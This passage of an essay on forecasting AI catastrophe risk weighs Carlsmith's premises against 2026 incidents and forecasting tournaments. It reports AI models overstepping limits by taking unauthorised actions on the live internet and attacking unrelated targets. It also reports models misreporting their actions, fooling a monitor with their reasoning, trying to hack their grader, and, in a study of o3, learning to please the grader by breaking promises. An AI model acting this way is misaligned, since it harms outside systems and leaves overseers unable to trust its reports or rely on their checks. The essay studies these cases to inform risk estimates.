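The assessment can reasonably be read as support for the third premise. Anthropic's checks before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe, so the model looked safe enough to deploy. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was happening. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given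 it internet access, so a configuration error can't explain that case.

The more reassuring reading is that the problem is narrow and becoming less common. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. In a reconstruction of one test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time. They could behave better or worse towards a real target.

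Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts. That rate is almost useless as a measure of risk, because a first scan flagged only 9.2 million of the transcripts for possible internet access. A better measure is the rate among the roughly 141,000 security-test transcripts that Anthropic searched first because it believed the models in them could have got online. These included six of the seven runs, or about one in 23,500. Even this rate would be a poor guide to ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to attack a computer and more safeguards are running.

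Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research studied whether training teaches a model to please its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and others learned the reverse. The researchers then gave every copy a coding task that forced it to choose between finishing and keeping an explicit promise.

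| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's behaviour depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. This is worrying because a model that aims to please its grader behaves just like one that shares its developers' aims, as long as the grader rewards the right things. Ordinary tests therefore can't distinguish the two, and the difference could appear once nobody is grading. This closely resembles the situation in Carlsmith's third premise, where dangerous systems look attractive to deploy.

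But these versions of o3 were not finished products, and o3 is now an old model. The 9% is also encouraging, since it suggests that developers could get a good deal of honesty from their models if they rewarded it reliably. And pleasing a grader is very different from seeking power over people, although Højmark and colleagues warn that in the extreme case a grader-pleasing model might try to seize control of the grading.

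### Steps that nobody has observed

The fourth premise hasn't been confirmed. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July comes closer than Anthropic's in one respect, because many agents acted together. By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task (including the AI company Hugging Face), sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack into the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

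Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than this one, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even that much damage might not reach Carlsmith's threshold of a trillion dollars, which is equivalent to a million incidents costing a million dollars each.

The fourth premise also concerns deployed systems, but Anthropic's models were running in tests, without the security safeguards it ships with its products. The company found that one of those safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A pessimist can reply that the damage was small only because the systems were still fairly weak, and that safeguards which stop today's models may not stop their successors. That is a reason for a forecaster to raise her credence that the premise will pass later, but not to mark it as passed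 now.

No one has observed anything like what the fifth premise describes. People would learn that a loss of control was permanent only by failing to reverse it, which would be too late to help. Estimates of that step will always depend on indirect evidence, such as how people respond to smaller failures.

### Whether people act on warnings

Carlsmith calls early, containable failures "warning shots". He thinks they should make people very worried, and that they are more useful the earlier they come. But he gives three reasons why they may not be enough.

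Noticing a problem in an AI system doesn't solve it. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch, so warnings may become rarer whether or not the systems are safer. A year without incidents could therefore mean that developers had fixed the problem or that the systems had learned to avoid getting caught. A forecaster who plans to treat a quiet year as good news should decide in advance what else she would need to see, such as independent tests that a model couldn't easily recognise.

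The last reason is that some people will ignore the warnings. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote.

In late 2026, OpenAI took a costly precaution. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported in September that the company had scrapped the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. OpenAI confirmed the decision, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported that tests had found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then describe its actions inaccurately.

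This decision should raise the probability of one of Carlsmith's premises and lower that of another. A leading company tried to build a model worth releasing and produced one that misbehaved, which is some evidence that alignment is hard. But the company found the problem in testing and gave up the release, which is evidence against the premise that dangerous systems will be deployed.

In November, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects that include alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where American companies are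 rarely more than a few months apart.

An optimist can point out that both companies gave something up before a disaster forced them to. Carlsmith's fifth premise is conditional on a trillion dollars of damage, and companies that act this early might respond far more strongly to a failure on that scale.

A pessimist can point out that these steps are small. In September, Amodei argued that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gained an extra year or two, and six weeks is about a ninth of a year. Neither decision binds any other company. Amodei also considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and his larger plan relies on governments and rival companies agreeing to limits. There is now direct evidence that companies will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but little evidence about whether they would sacrifice enough.

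These decisions also affect how people should judge the forecasts later. Amodei objects to treating AI like a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what people do. If an alarming forecast leads companies to take precautions and nothing goes wrong, that outcome shows neither that the forecast was too high nor that the precautions were necessary.

### Two readers of the same evidence

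Suppose two people accept all these facts and revise Carlsmith's original credences. Their numbers are invented.

| Premise | Carlsmith in 2021 | Reassured reader | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 97% | 97% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 97% | 97% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 50% | 75% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 25% | 50% |
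| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **3.4%** | **20%** |

The reassured reader now thinks catastrophe is less likely than Carlsmith did in 2021, even though she is nearly certain of two premises that Carlsmith doubted. She thinks the incidents point to a fault that developers are fixing, and the shelved model suggests that companies will stop when they should. The worried reader thinks the same events show developers failing to align their systems and companies responding with small gestures. His estimate is about six times hers, and the whole difference comes from the third, fourth and fifth premises.

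So news that AI is advancing faster than expected won't settle their disagreement, because both already accept that the systems are coming. It could still raise both estimates if fast progress leaves less time to fix problems.

### How far forecasters move when someone grants a step

Groups of forecasters have shown a similar pattern. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions and tried to persuade one another. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts. When asked to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters raised their estimate from about 0.2% to 1%.

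Quadrupling is a large change, and there is a limit to how large such a change can be. An outcome is at least as likely as the step and the outcome together, so

P(outcome) ≥ P(step) × P(outcome given the step)

Dividing both sides by P(step) × P(outcome) shows that assuming a step happens can multiply the outcome's probability by at most 1 / P(step). If a forecaster's estimate quadruples on the assumption of AGI by 2070, they must have thought AGI by then was at most 25% likely. The medians of a group needn't obey this rule exactly. For someone who now thinks AGI by 2070 is 90% likely, assuming it happens can multiply the estimate by at most about 1.11. Even after assuming AGI, the typical superforecaster was 99% confident that AI wouldn't cause extinction, so most of that confidence must have come from later steps.

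The superforecasters have already done badly on one short-range question. Their median forecast for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. GPT-4, which came out in early 2023, seems to have cost about $60 million. But early results like this favour people who expect fast progress, because until 2030 is over, events can disprove a prediction that something won't happen by then but not a prediction that it will.

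The institute then ran an eight-week project, in the spring of 2023, to find out why the two sides disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how it brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Participants read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried expert 31.

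| Median estimate | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| When AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups barely converged, and many participants whose estimates changed didn't attribute the change to the debate. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. The groups agreed almost exactly about whether powerful AI would arrive this century, but disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

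One of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. A yes would worry the sceptics, who gave little weight to theory but said they would respond to demonstrations, while a no would reassure the experts. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. They point out that if any single question could be expected to settle the matter, the groups would already disagree less.

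The sceptics also wanted to see whether AI would show harmful power-seeking or help develop lethal technologies, while the experts cared more about progress in alignment research. Economic effects and most measures of AI progress, which dominate public discussion, mattered little to either group. Both groups would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds.

The incidents of 2026 were a mild version of the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for. Agents broke out of tests and attacked real systems, but Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in its four cases, so those cases, at least, leave open whether AI systems would try to avoid shutdown. A sceptic who tripled her estimate because of the incidents would still put it at 0.36%.

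The worried experts were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future. A commenter on the project suggested that this difference might come less from temperament than from the positions themselves, because people who expect a break with history have to explain how it will happen, whereas those who don't can point to the historical record. It seems right, as another commenter replied, that this explains why the worried side needs long arguments but doesn't make those arguments any more reliable.

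### Counting evidence before it arrives

A forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. She can still sometimes know which way her estimate will probably move, so expecting to be more worried in five years is often, but not always, a reason to be more worried now.

The forecaster who was at 65% on the fourth premise expected small incidents in most futures, whether or not a trillion-dollar failure followed. She had about a 90% chance of seeing a small incident, which would raise her estimate to 69%, and about a 10% chance of seeing none, which would lower it to 32%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average about 65%, so her estimate already accounted for both possibilities.

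Estimates of some risks therefore rise before they fall. The traveller has about a 66% chance of making all four connections before her ferry. If there is a 10% chance that the crossing makes her seasick, her chance of being seasick is 6.6% at breakfast and moves closer to 10% with each connection she makes, although the crossing will probably be smooth. Similarly, a person who expects powerful AI and thinks it will probably turn out safe can expect to get somewhat more worried as it approaches.

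If a forecaster's estimate is honest, the chance that it will ever rise to *x* times its present value is at most 1/*x*, because otherwise the average of her future estimates would exceed the present one. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% can't think there is more than a 12% chance that it will ever reach 1%, or more than a 1.2% chance that it will ever reach 10%.

Suppose she says that a convincing demonstration of AI seeking power would raise her estimate to 5%, and that there is a 20% chance of seeing one by 2030. Her estimate today should then be at least 20% × 5%, or 1%, which is about eight times the one she gave. She could also resolve the inconsistency by lowering either of her two new answers.

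The rule applies to pessimists too. Someone who is 95% sure of catastrophe might admit that there is a 30% chance of progress in alignment that would bring him down to 50%. Even if he became completely certain of catastrophe in every other case, his average would be

0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 100% = 85%

so 95% is too high.

Carlsmith found this problem in his own numbers, which explains much of the increase he left unexplained in his 2022 note. His 2021 figures implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if APS systems arrived. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be far more worried than that. He trusted that reaction and raised his estimate without waiting for such machines to arrive. New AI models also kept alarming him even when they were about as good as he had predicted, because he had believed his forecast without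 fully imagining it coming true.

A person's future reaction isn't always a good guide to what to believe now. A woman who is afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once she is on the plane, but that gives her no reason to raise her estimate at home. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen much more evidence by then. He would have to take his future self's reaction equally seriously if it were calmer than he expected.

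The limit also makes it possible to tell whether evidence or mood is moving an estimate. Suppose someone expects her estimate of the chance of catastrophe to keep swinging between 20% and 30%. A rise from 20% to 30% can have at most a two-thirds chance. A fall from 30% to 20% raises her estimate of avoiding catastrophe from 70% to 80%, so it can have at most a seven-eighths chance. The chance of ten such rises and falls is less than 0.5%. If she expects them anyway, she is probably remembering different arguments on different days, and should try to weigh all the arguments together.

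A sceptic should still give the estimate that the evidence now supports, even if it is far from her old one. If she said 0.12% in 2023 and finds 10% reasonable today, her estimate has risen by an amount she should have thought very unlikely in 2023. She may have seen very surprising evidence, but more likely 0.12% was too low to begin with.
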